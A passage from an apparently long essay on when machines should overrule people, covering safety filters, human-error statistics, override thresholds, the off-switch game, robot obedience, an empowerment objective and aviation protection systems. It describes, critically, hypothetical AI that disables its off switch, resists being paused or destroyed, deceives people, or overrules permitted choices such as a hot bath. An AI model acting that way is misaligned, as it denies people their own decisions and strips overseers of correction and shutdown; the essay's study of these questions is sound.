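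Each person drove alone for five minutes, then for ten minutes under one of three conditions, then alone for another five. In the middle session, 29 people had the control-barrier filter, 29 had the last-resort filter and 25 had no filter. They all knew only that an AI might help them. Both filters used the same learned estimate of V, so any difference between them came from how they intervened. Arrows on the screen showed drivers when and how the filter was changing their input.

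Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no safety failures. They left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter, but they did not have significantly fewer collisions. The barrier filter was also slightly safer than the last-resort filter, though the difference was not significant.

More surprisingly, drivers with the barrier filter reported feeling more in control of the car than drivers with the last-resort filter, even though the barrier filter intervened for more of the driving time (30.3 percent against 19.7 percent). Its average change to the driver's input was smaller, at 0.184 against 0.305, on a measure that combines steering, throttle and brake, each scaled from −1 to 1. Drivers without a filter gave the highest ratings for control, but their ratings did not differ significantly from the barrier group's. In the last-resort group, the sense of control fell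 from the first session to the second.

The barrier filter also gave a smoother ride than the last-resort filter, according to both the measurements and the drivers' own ratings, and comfort did not differ significantly from driving without a filter. Drivers with the barrier filter were more satisfied overall than those in either of the other groups.

Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise agency. That is a little strong, because finding no difference among groups of 25 to 29 people does not show that there is none. The drivers were also volunteers from one university, in a seat that did not move, with ten minutes' exposure. In the last session, both groups using the filter got slower while the unassisted group kept improving, which may mean that they had relied on the filter instead of learning. That difference was not significant either, but one would expect such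 an effect to grow with years of use.

Another experiment found more disagreement among users. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people operated a robot remotely with several kinds of assistance. Some preferred no assistance and others preferred the barrier-based kind. Participants reported feeling less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended.

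A shared goal may explain much of the racing result. Hardly anyone at Silverstone wants to drive onto the grass, so the filter changed only how drivers pursued a goal they already had. The mother wants a hot bath, which the robot is set to prevent. Even if the valve closed gradually as the water warmed, she would still end up with a lukewarm bath.

The study offers some support to both sides of the larger argument. Defenders of supervision can say that well-designed machines prevent accidents without making people feel pushed around. But if people feel in control while a machine changes their commands almost a third of the time, their feelings don't reliably warn them that they are losing control, and a supervising system could take on a good deal of authority before anyone complained.

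### Who writes the failure set

The designer has to decide what goes in the failure set, because the mathematics does not determine it. The filter only calculates how to stay out of that set. Wang and colleagues state that the set encodes what the designer wants. In one of their examples, a small vehicle on a race track must keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s. A vehicle standing still on an empty track has therefore failed, even though it is safe in the ordinary sense.

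A filter can be the least restrictive one possible for a given failure set and still be very restrictive if that set is too large. If the designers of the bath robot have declared water above 38°C a failure, even the least restrictive filter will keep the mother from having her bath. On the flooded road, the assumed braking rate limits how fast the driver may approach the water, but she can still drive slowly up to the edge. She cannot cross it at any speed, even if she has lived there for forty years and knows the water is ankle-deep, because someone put the water in the failure set.

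Oh and colleagues faced such a choice. They did not train their filter to expect the other car to ram the driver, partly because the simulator does not let its users control the other cars. They also say that such a filter would have ruled out driving side by side, so nobody could have overtaken. To make racing possible, they had to give up any guarantee against collisions. Their second reason is sensible, and it rests on a judgement about what racing is for, which they could not have got from calculating V.

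They describe the conditions under which a filter must work, including the failure set, as a kind of social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers. That fairly describes what the limits ought to be, but in practice the manufacturer writes the contract, perhaps with a regulator watching, and most of the people bound by it never see it. One of the four tests of control is who sets the limits, and here it is whoever writes the failure set and picks the assumptions behind V.

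More people may soon be able to set limits for machines. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single filter that takes constraints in ordinary language, so nobody has to train a new one for each rule. The filter does not guarantee that the machine will respect a constraint, performs worse on unfamiliar ones, and handles only certain types, such as avoiding an object. If the method improves, the mother, her daughter, the care home and its insurer could each tell the robot their own limits, and someone would have to decide whose limits applied.

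### When harm has no distance

Bajcsy and Fisac want to extend safety filters from cars to AI systems in general, including chatbots. Their failure set covers states in which a person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracised or psychologically harmed. They put people's values into the objective, where the system can trade them off against one another, and treat needs as constraints that it must always satisfy.

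They suggest four sources for these constraints:

- Designers can write down rules that society has agreed on.
- The system can draw on common sense it has picked up from its training data, such as that people should not be electrocuted.
- A user can state a need directly, such as a severe allergy.
- The system can infer an unstated need from someone's behaviour, which raises the separate problem of working out what a person really wants.

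In all the examples, somebody or something adds a limit, and none shows a person removing one, as the mother would like to do.

Some harms, such as overspending, fit the scheme. Pandya and colleagues gave a shopping agent a budget of 50 dollars and defined the margin as the budget minus the total in the cart. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout, so it had to plan ahead, and it stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts. The scheme works here because money comes in units, the software can read the total, and the user set the limit.

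Ostracism has no unit of measurement, and if a designer invented a score for it, the filter would protect the score rather than the person. The software also cannot detect the harm directly. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may have no way of telling that it has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore have the filter avoid every state in which the system judges that a failure may have occurred. The less information the system has about a person, the more states the filter must avoid. The function f is also unavailable, because nobody has equations for how a conversation today will affect a person's feelings next week. Models learned from data can replace those equations, but Bajcsy and Fisac expect such models to give only statistical assurances, not guarantees, for the foreseeable future.

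Medicine brings a further difficulty because a patient's needs can conflict. The patient whose pump withholds the painkiller needs to keep breathing but also needs pain relief. If the designers put both suffocation and severe pain in the failure set, and allow for the worst reaction any patient might have to the drug, there may be no dose that is certain to avoid both. The safe set is then empty, so the filter has no safe command to choose. To get a working pump, the designers must leave something out or accept some probability of harm. They make that trade-off in advance for every patient, whereas doctors make it at the bedside for one patient at a time.

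Designers will be tempted to leave pain out of the failure set, because an overdose is easier to define and easier to blame on the pump. They may also overestimate how safe it is to withhold the drug as a fallback, just as they might with stopping a car. In a driving simulation by Pandya and colleagues, the filter with the fewest recorded failures simply stopped the run when it detected danger. It got no more cars safely to the goal than having no filter at all, and a real car at speed cannot stop instantly. Similarly, a pump that withholds a dose has no overdose to record, and its software registers no failure unless pain is in the failure set.

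## What counts as human error, and when a machine should disobey

The doctor whose pump withholds the painkiller may not have made an error. Step 3 of the argument, expansion, depends on machines erring less than people, and nobody can test that without deciding which human actions count as errors.

Most of the vocabulary for human error comes from the psychologist James Reason. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a review of medical definitions, quotes his definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". The standard is therefore the person's own goal. *Analysis of Human Performance Deficiencies Associated With Surgical Adverse Events* explains that Reason also separated failures to carry out a plan from failures in the plan itself. In a slip, the person does something she did not mean to do, while in a mistake she does what she meant to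 do but the plan is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a safety rule, though people can also knowingly take a risk without breaking any rule.

Suppose the pump's limit is 20 milligrams an hour, and on four different nights the doctor enters 50.

| | What happened | Her answer if the pump asks "50?" |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | She meant 5 and pressed an extra key | "No, 5" |
| Mistake | She believes the bag holds a weaker drug | "Yes" |
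| Violation | The hospital requires a second signature above 20, but nobody else is on duty | "Yes" |
| Chosen risk | The patient has become tolerant of the drug, knows the danger and prefers it to the pain | "Yes" |

The pump receives the same number every night. Asking the doctor to confirm the number would catch only the slip. To catch the mistake, the pump would have to show her what is in the bag. On the last two nights she has made no error, and she may have chosen the right dose.

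Writers disagree about what counts as human error. The American report *To Err is Human* counts both slips and mistakes as errors, whereas *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* uses the word only for slips and lapses of memory. Two hospitals using these different definitions could therefore report different error rates from identical records.

*Fallibility, performance, patient safety and teamwork*, a paper on surgery, describes almost all violations as well intended and based on experience, or as essential workarounds. They can still do serious harm, for example when a surgeon carries on after noticing a hole in a glove. According to *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants*, violations have more to do with attitudes and social factors, and errors with limits on how people process information. A machine that blocked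 every violation would stop some reckless acts, but also many workarounds that keep a short-staffed ward running.

It is harder to tell a chosen risk from a mistake. If the doctor thinks the dose has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping the patient's breathing, and the true chance is 1 in 20, she has knowingly accepted a risk but misjudged its size. The pump's software may have better data on the odds, but it has no data on how much pain this patient is willing to bear. That is a reason for the pump to display the odds and leave the decision to the doctor.

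Accident statistics often merge errors and violations. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* attributes 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea to "human failure", a heading that covers both.

### The 94 percent

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used to state on its website that 94 percent of serious crashes are due to human error. On the page, which Vice quotes, the agency called this a "critical and tragic fact" and based its case for automated vehicles on it.

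The figure comes from NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008). Between July 2005 and December 2007, researchers listened to emergency radio and drove to crash scenes, where they interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the road and the vehicles. They covered 5,471 crashes that happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and in which an ambulance was sent and a car or other light vehicle was towed. They weighted the sample to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide.

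For each crash, the researchers normally recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable. This is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent, and could not determine it in the rest. The same summary warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

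Two of the survey's cases show why the warning matters. In the first, a pickup truck lost control in heavy rain while overtaking a minivan. Its rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre, and the driver felt the back of the truck slip. The researchers recorded the tyres as an associated factor but gave the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions". In the second, a woman drove past a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered, and the researchers attributed the crash to the road. New tyres would have prevented the first crash and trimming the branches would have prevented the second, but only the first is counted in the 94 percent attributed to drivers.

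The 2 percent figure for vehicles is also unreliable, because the researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and mostly noted faults they could see from outside. A witness before Maine's legislature still attached the summary to testimony against vehicle safety inspections, arguing that mechanical failure causes only 2 percent of accidents.

The driver category includes more than errors in Reason's sense. Failing to look properly, or looking without seeing, accounts for about 20 percent of it, and distraction inside the vehicle for another 11 percent. These are errors. But falling asleep and physical impairments such as heart attacks make up between 5 and 6 percent, and they are hardly actions. Driving too fast for the conditions or for a curve, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres and aggressive driving add up to about 20 percent. The survey's categories do not separate the drivers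 in this last group who misjudged the road from those who knew what they were doing.

Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, campaigned against the figure. She told the Associated Press that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility" for safety, including the government (republished in Transport Topics as *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*). NHTSA removed it from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). Her objection follows Reason's distinction between two approaches to accidents, summarised in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*. Investigators who take the person approach blame an individual for inattention or carelessness, while those who take the system approach expect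 people to err and attribute errors to working conditions. NASA's notice for one of Homendy's lectures, *True or False? 94% of Traffic Crashes Are Due to Human Error* (2023), adds that automated systems are not immune to human error either, presumably because people design them.

The figure gives some support to supervision. If the last failure before most crashes is the driver's, a machine that brakes in time could prevent many of them, whatever led up to that failure. But the figure does not show that a machine would drive better. People were doing nearly all the driving, so most of the last failures were bound to be theirs. To show that machines err less, we would need to compare how often machines and people crash on the same roads in the same weather.

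The figure also can't be used to decide when a machine should overrule a driver. The survey looked at what drivers had done before known crashes, whereas a machine in a car has to estimate whether what the driver is doing now will lead to one. Even if drivers caused every crash, nearly all their decisions would still be harmless.

### When to override

Suppose a machine receives an order and estimates that it is an error with probability p. If the order is an error and the machine carries it out, the loss is B. If the order is right and the machine blocks it, the loss is C. Carrying out the order has an expected loss of p × B, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Blocking is better when

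p > C / (B + C)

Suppose blocking a mistaken order prevents 100 units of harm (B = 100) and blocking a correct one causes 1 (C = 1). The threshold is then 1/101, so the machine should block any order with more than about a 1 percent chance of being an error. Near the threshold, about 99 of every 100 blocked orders were correct. The designer can still defend blocking them, because the 99 needless refusals cause 99 units of harm and the one useful refusal prevents 100.

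The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. With B at 10,000, it is about 0.01 percent. A designer who weighs a death against an inconvenience will therefore get a machine that overrules people on the slightest doubt, however competent they are. Step 2 of the argument requires only a large enough gap between B and C, so it can hold without a low opinion of people.

A great deal then depends on what C includes. Designers will probably set it for a typical case, such as a doctor who has to wait ten minutes for a colleague to release the dose. For a patient in agony C might be 50, and the threshold would rise to a third. Nor does the formula include any cost for overruling someone who was wrong. Some people would rather make their own mistakes than have a machine correct them. If being overruled costs a person A whether or not she was right, blocking is better only when

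p > (C + A) / (B + C)

With A at 5, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 6 percent. If A is larger than B, the threshold is above 100 percent, so the machine should never intervene. Many people would probably rule out intervention in their choice of whom to marry, but few would rule it out for a mistyped dose.

The harm done by a refusal can also depend on what else the machine has blocked. Climbers lose little if it closes one mountain while others are open, but they lose a great deal if it closes the last one. A machine that assesses each refusal separately, as though the rest of the world stayed the same, will badly underestimate the harm of closing the last mountain.

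Designers can also go wrong by setting p, the probability that the order is an error, to the probability that the order leads to harm, which software can estimate more easily. The two are often close for a slip or a mistake, but a risk that someone chooses can lead to harm without being an error. The mother's hot bath may have a 2 percent chance of scalding her and no chance of being an error, since she wants it hot. If the designer uses the probability of harm for p, the machine will treat her choice as a malfunction, and correcting it will be paternalism, meaning interference with people against their will for their own good, rather than error correction.

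Asking for confirmation is often better than either obeying or refusing, but the right response depends on the kind of error as well as its probability. Suppose an order has a 2 percent chance of being an error, B is 100, C is 1, and asking adds a loss of 0.1. Obeying then has an expected loss of 2, and blocking has an expected loss of 0.98. If nine in ten errors are slips that the doctor would notice when asked, asking has an expected loss of 0.3 and is the best choice. If half are slips and the rest are mistakes that she would confirm, the expected loss from asking rises to 1.1, and blocking is better.

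### The off-switch game

The threshold rule treats B and C as known, but a machine may be unsure what the person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small model to show that this uncertainty can give the machine a reason to defer. The model concerns a person stopping a robot, but the reasoning also applies when a robot has to decide whether to let a person have her way.

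The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person. It is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be positive or negative. She knows roughly what U is, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let her decide whether to stop it.

Say that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Her decision gives the robot information about U,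 unlike a shutdown caused by lightning.

If she decides wrongly 30 percent of the time, waiting is worth 6 × 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = 3, which is still better than acting. At 40 percent, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 5 percent of the time. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than its own best guess.

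For the general case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot should defer when

σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better for her. The left side is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions track what is good for her. On the right, Pr(correction) is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess, and |μ| is the robot's expected loss if she does so for no good reason.

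They illustrate the other extreme with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. They add that this would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the concern is the toddler's limited reasoning. This distinction matters for the design of care robots, because the mother needs help to bathe but can decide for herself how she likes her bath.

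Making a robot very uncertain may keep it deferential, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes it worse at choosing what to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) generalises the model and finds the same need for balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

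The model covers a single decision, and the person's use of the switch is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. If deference rests on uncertainty, it will weaken as machines learn what people want, even if nobody decides that it should. This could happen more slowly where a person knows facts that the machine does not, because the machine can then have reason to defer to her even when it knows what she wants.

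### A robot that learns which orders to ignore

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied what happens when a robot learns a person's preferences from a long series of her orders. They want a self-driving car to yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident.

Imagine a woman who tells her car each morning which of ten routes to take. The routes differ in ten features, such as time, tolls and scenery, and the options change daily. Her preferences are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature. A route's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. Only she knows θ, but both she and the car aim to get her the most valuable route. She gives an order, and the car decides whether to follow it.

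She is "noisily rational", meaning she chooses each route with a probability proportional to exp(value/β). When β is close to zero she nearly always picks the best route, and when it is very large she picks at random. In most of the paper's simulations β is 2. At that setting, if she had only two routes and one was worth 2 units more, she would choose the better one about 73 percent of the time.

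Milli and colleagues compare a robot that always obeys with robots that estimate θ from past orders and then do whatever is best according to that estimate. They define obedience as the probability that a robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the average extra value it obtains compared with following every order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain has to come from disobeying.

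The best possible robot averages over all the preferences the person it serves might have, weighted by how probable each is given her orders so far. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational. Since nobody is, a robot built to serve someone as well as possible will sometimes disobey her.

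The robot also disobeys more over time. Early on, it has little information about the woman and mostly has to follow her orders. As its estimate of θ improves, its obedience falls towards the share of her orders that are optimal. If she picks the best route on 60 percent of mornings, the car will eventually overrule her on the other 40 percent. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by overruling her, though it also takes longer to learn from her.

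This is much more intrusive than a safety filter, which interferes only to prevent a defined failure. The car in the model would overrule her to save ten seconds, because value in the model depends only on which route the car takes, not on who chose it. In the threshold rule, this means A is zero. The theorem shows that perfect obedience makes people worse off if they care only about results. It cannot show that people should want a disobedient car, because it leaves out the value of choosing for oneself, which is the main reason to object to one.

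The results also assume that the robot has the right model of the person, and Milli and colleagues spend much of the paper on what happens when that model is wrong. One possible fault is a wrong value for β, the estimate of how error-prone she is, to which the best possible robot is sensitive. If its designer sets β too high, perhaps after reading that humans cause 94 percent of crashes, the robot will treat her orders as noise and rely on its initial assumptions about what people like.

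A simpler robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes her past orders most probable. A wrong β does not change its actions, because it rescales all the weights equally, which leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged. If the size of the weights is suitably limited, this robot follows her first order whenever some possible preference would make it the best choice. Milli and colleagues recommend this robot partly because it gives people the benefit of the doubt.

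If the robot's model is missing a feature the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than if it had simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues warn that the autonomy advantage can turn into "rebellion regret". Irrelevant extra features do much less harm. They make the robot more obedient than it would be with the correct model, but it still learns to outperform blind obedience.

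The bath robot is an extreme case. Suppose its designer included only scalding risk and water use in its model of human preferences, and assumed that everybody wants less of both. A hot bath uses as much water as a lukewarm one and is riskier, so no preference in the model would favour it. The robot would therefore attribute the mother's order to error every evening. Her persistence would never count as evidence that she likes hot baths, because the model doesn't include that preference.

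Milli and colleagues propose a test for this fault. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and meanwhile checks how often a maximum-likelihood robot would have followed each order if it had been the first. With a good model, it would nearly always have done so. If the rate is much lower, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They advise aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and erring on the side of obedience in the meantime.

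Both this paper and *The Off-Switch Game* are theoretical. They use equations to model people who make random errors, and the simulated preferences are random numbers. Real people err in patterns, such as putting off something they want or acting on a false belief. Milli and colleagues mention both as problems for future work.

### Preserving the power to choose

Later researchers have questioned whether a robot should guess what people want at all. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, design an objective for a robot that tries to keep people able to reach a wide range of possible goals, without forming beliefs about which goals they actually have.

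They start with the probability that a person would reach a given goal, reduced somewhat for delay. They apply an exponent greater than 1 (they favour squaring), add up the results for all possible goals, and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has 2 bits of power, which matches the number of yes-or-no questions used earlier to measure a town council's remaining choice. If each of the four goals has only a 50 percent chance, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the person has 0 bits, because squaring favours reliable options. The robot then combines everyone's power, giving priority to those with the least. In some cases, no gain to one person could make up for taking away another's last choice between two goals.

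Heitzig and Potham work out how such a robot would behave in several very simple situations. It would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying, in case the order is a mistake. In one example, a person wants either A or B, presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time, and loses 1 percent of the value with each step of delay. If the robot obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. With one confirmation it rises to about 0.96, and with two it falls slightly because of the delay and the extra chances to press the wrong button. The robot asks once and then obeys. In Milli and colleagues' model, the robot could only obey or disobey.

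The robot would also make binding commitments about how it will respond to particular orders, because people can plan better when they know what a machine will do. A pump that was bound to deliver any dose a doctor confirmed would be far easier to work with than one that reassessed each order every night.

Other predictions are less comforting. The robot would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected that they most probably would not. It would usually let people pause it, but less readily if they depended heavily on its help, and it would probably prevent them from destroying it. It might also deceive people about one another if the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power as the objective measures it. That argument is hard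 to accept in the case of deception, and the objective would also make a robot difficult to get rid of when people needed it most.

Counting possible goals also does little to help the mother. Suppose she can reach 1,000 goals for certain, one of which is a hot bath. Losing that goal lowers her score by about 0.0014 bits. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a scald that left her with only one reachable goal would lower it by about 0.01 bits on a simple average, roughly seven times as much, and the objective's aversion to risk would widen the gap. The robot might therefore keep the bath lukewarm to protect the other 999 goals, even though she wants none of them. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals that it learns she actually has. This would help, but it brings back the problem of the missing feature.

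Their paper has no experiments. They prove results for the toy situations, but some of the other predictions, including those about harm and false beliefs, are hypotheses. They plan a companion paper on larger simulations and call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### How to refuse

Robots can also disobey more or less tactfully. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) built a simulated environment for training robots to respond to risky orders. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

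They also asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short stories in which someone gives a robot a dangerous order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate too heavy for it to lift safely. Each participant saw one of the robot's three responses to each story. Robots that complied scored 2.84 for trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Robots that refused with concern scored 6.11, and those that refused but offered something safer, such as fetching a dolly for the crate, scored 6.20.

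In the simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70 percent of risky orders. Training brought this below 2 percent. The lowest rate, 1.3 percent, came from a method that rules out compliance when the estimated risk is high. With unfamiliar simulated users and noisier information, that method's rate rose to 8.3 percent and it refused about twice as often. These results contradict the statement in the paper's abstract that the method eliminates unsafe compliance.

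When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed a standard trained robot's ability to ask questions and suggest alternatives, the share of risky orders that led to harm rose from 1.7 to 5 percent. The robot also got much worse at telling which orders to refuse, and its score on a standard measure of this, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This fits the earlier calculation that asking can work better than either obeying or blocking, but the result is partly built into the simulation, because asking for clarification automatically makes the robot's estimate of the risk more accurate.

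The supervisor can still lift the crate himself, but the mother cannot get past a closed valve, and even a kind explanation would leave her without warm water. The high trust ratings also come from stories in which the order was plainly dangerous and the robot was right to refuse. None of the 54 participants rated a robot that refused a sensible order, so the study gives no estimate of C.

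## Where machines already overrule people

Machines have overruled pilots, train drivers and reactor operators for decades, so we can check steps 1 and 2 of the argument, delegation and override, against real cases. The systems below vary widely in how much control they leave to the operator.

| System | What it may stop | Can the person overrule it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance in fighter jets | Flying into the ground | Yes, if conscious |
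| Airbus flight-envelope limits | Stalling, banking too steeply, overstressing the airframe | Only by switching off equipment the limits depend on |
| Original nose-down software of the Boeing 737 MAX | Flying with the nose too high | Yes, with two switches, if the pilots recognise the fault |
| Collision avoidance between airliners | Nothing directly; it tells pilots to climb or descend | Physically yes, but the rules require them to comply |
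| Automatic train protection | Speeding and passing stop signals | Not while the train is over its limit |
| Emergency braking in cars | Hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian | Usually, by steering or pressing hard on the accelerator |
| Speed assistance in cars | Speeding | Yes |
| Automatic reactor shutdown | Running outside set limits | No |
| Grid protection relays | Short circuits, overloads and unsafe connections | Not in the fraction of a second they take |
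| Infusion pumps with hard limits | Doses above the limit | Only by leaving the pump's list of drugs |
| AI in breast screening | Nothing | Yes, radiologists decide |

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out while turning an F-16 at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when it rolled upright, climbed and levelled off.

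The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. It predicts the jet's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and prompts the pilot if a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control. It is a last-resort filter like the one in the flooded-road example, except that the hazard is the ground instead of water.

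The system has to meet three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because F-16 pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that put it first would pull them up long before they were in danger, making low-level missions impossible. Williamson's humanoids had the opposite ranking. Pilots can also override the system, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, so strictly speaking it has no authority to overrule a pilot who is awake and disagrees with it.

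Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved vary with their date. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The highest official figure is from 2022, when the Air Force counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) describes further upgrades but gives no newer total.

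Flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. If both figures are right, it can prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The F-35 has had the system since 2019.

Most of these pilots were probably conscious, since The Aviationist gives spatial disorientation as the most common cause of the automatic recoveries. A disoriented pilot may feel that the jet is flying level when it is upside down and diving. In Reason's terms this is a mistake, and asking the pilot to confirm the dive would not catch it. This is also one of the easiest cases for override, because no pilot wants to hit the ground and the machine has much better information about where the ground is.

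Even so, the Air Force took a long time to adopt it. Engineers had a fully working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, noticed that the study he had been given listed accidents without the flying hours needed to calculate accident rates. He added the hours and found that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The system entered service eleven years later.

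The Navy relied on warnings for even longer, though warnings often fail. An International Air Transport Association review of 51 accidents and incidents found that pilots had not responded adequately to the terrain warning in 47 percent of them. Pilots presumably do better in general, since the sample includes only flights that went wrong. After a series of fatal crashes, the Marine Corps tested automatic ground collision avoidance on its older F/A-18s. Some test flights, over flat desert and mountains, only checked that the system would not activate when it shouldn't, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides*. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that by September 2026 the Navy was about to start fitting newer jets too. A related system that prevents mid-air collisions has been delayed since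 flight tests in 2017 by the lack of a suitable data link between aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory.

Garmin's Autoland, a more ambitious device for small civilian aircraft, takes full control when the pilot stops responding, picks an airport, talks to the control tower and lands. More than 2,500 aircraft carry it, according to Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, but it has been used in only one recorded emergency. In December 2025 a Beechcraft Super King Air lost cabin pressure near Denver and Autoland engaged. SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were ready to take back control. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* (2026) reports that they left Autoland in charge because of the "complexity" of the situation. Autoland did not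 overrule the pilots, who were qualified and could have landed the aircraft themselves.

The military is also testing AI in this role. In late 2025 an AI system aboard an experimental jet, the X-62A Vista, detected a simulated missile and dodged it without the pilot's control (Defense One, 2026). The test pilots had agreed to this beforehand.

### Airliners and bad sensors

Airbus restricts its pilots more than most manufacturers do. Since the A320 of 1988, computers have interpreted the pilot's stick movements and directed the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent a stall, keep the bank angle below 67 degrees and limit the load on the airframe to 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. This counts as correction in the grades of severity set out earlier. Boeing's 777 has similar limits, but they count as resistance because its pilots can exceed them by using more force.

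The A320 family and the Boeing 737s of the same generation, which have no such hard limits, have had similarly low rates of fatal accidents. The two families differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the limits are useless, but they have not produced an obvious gain like the one in fighters.

Airbus automation has not clearly caused a disaster, though Hackaday associates two crashes with it. In 1988 an A320 flew into trees during a low pass at an air show, and three people died. The official explanation is pilot error, but some blamed the automation for interfering when the pilot tried to climb away. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. Without reliable data, the autopilot disconnected and handed control back to the pilots, and the computers dropped the stall protection. A pilot then held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all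 228 people aboard died.

A less famous case is closer to the scenario. In November 2014 a Lufthansa A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. These sensors measure the angle at which air meets the wing, which the computers use to calculate how close the aircraft is to a stall. The computers used the readings from the two sensors that agreed, rejected the correct reading from the third, and put the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained full control. They then switched off a unit that fed data to the computers, which disabled the automatic stall protection.

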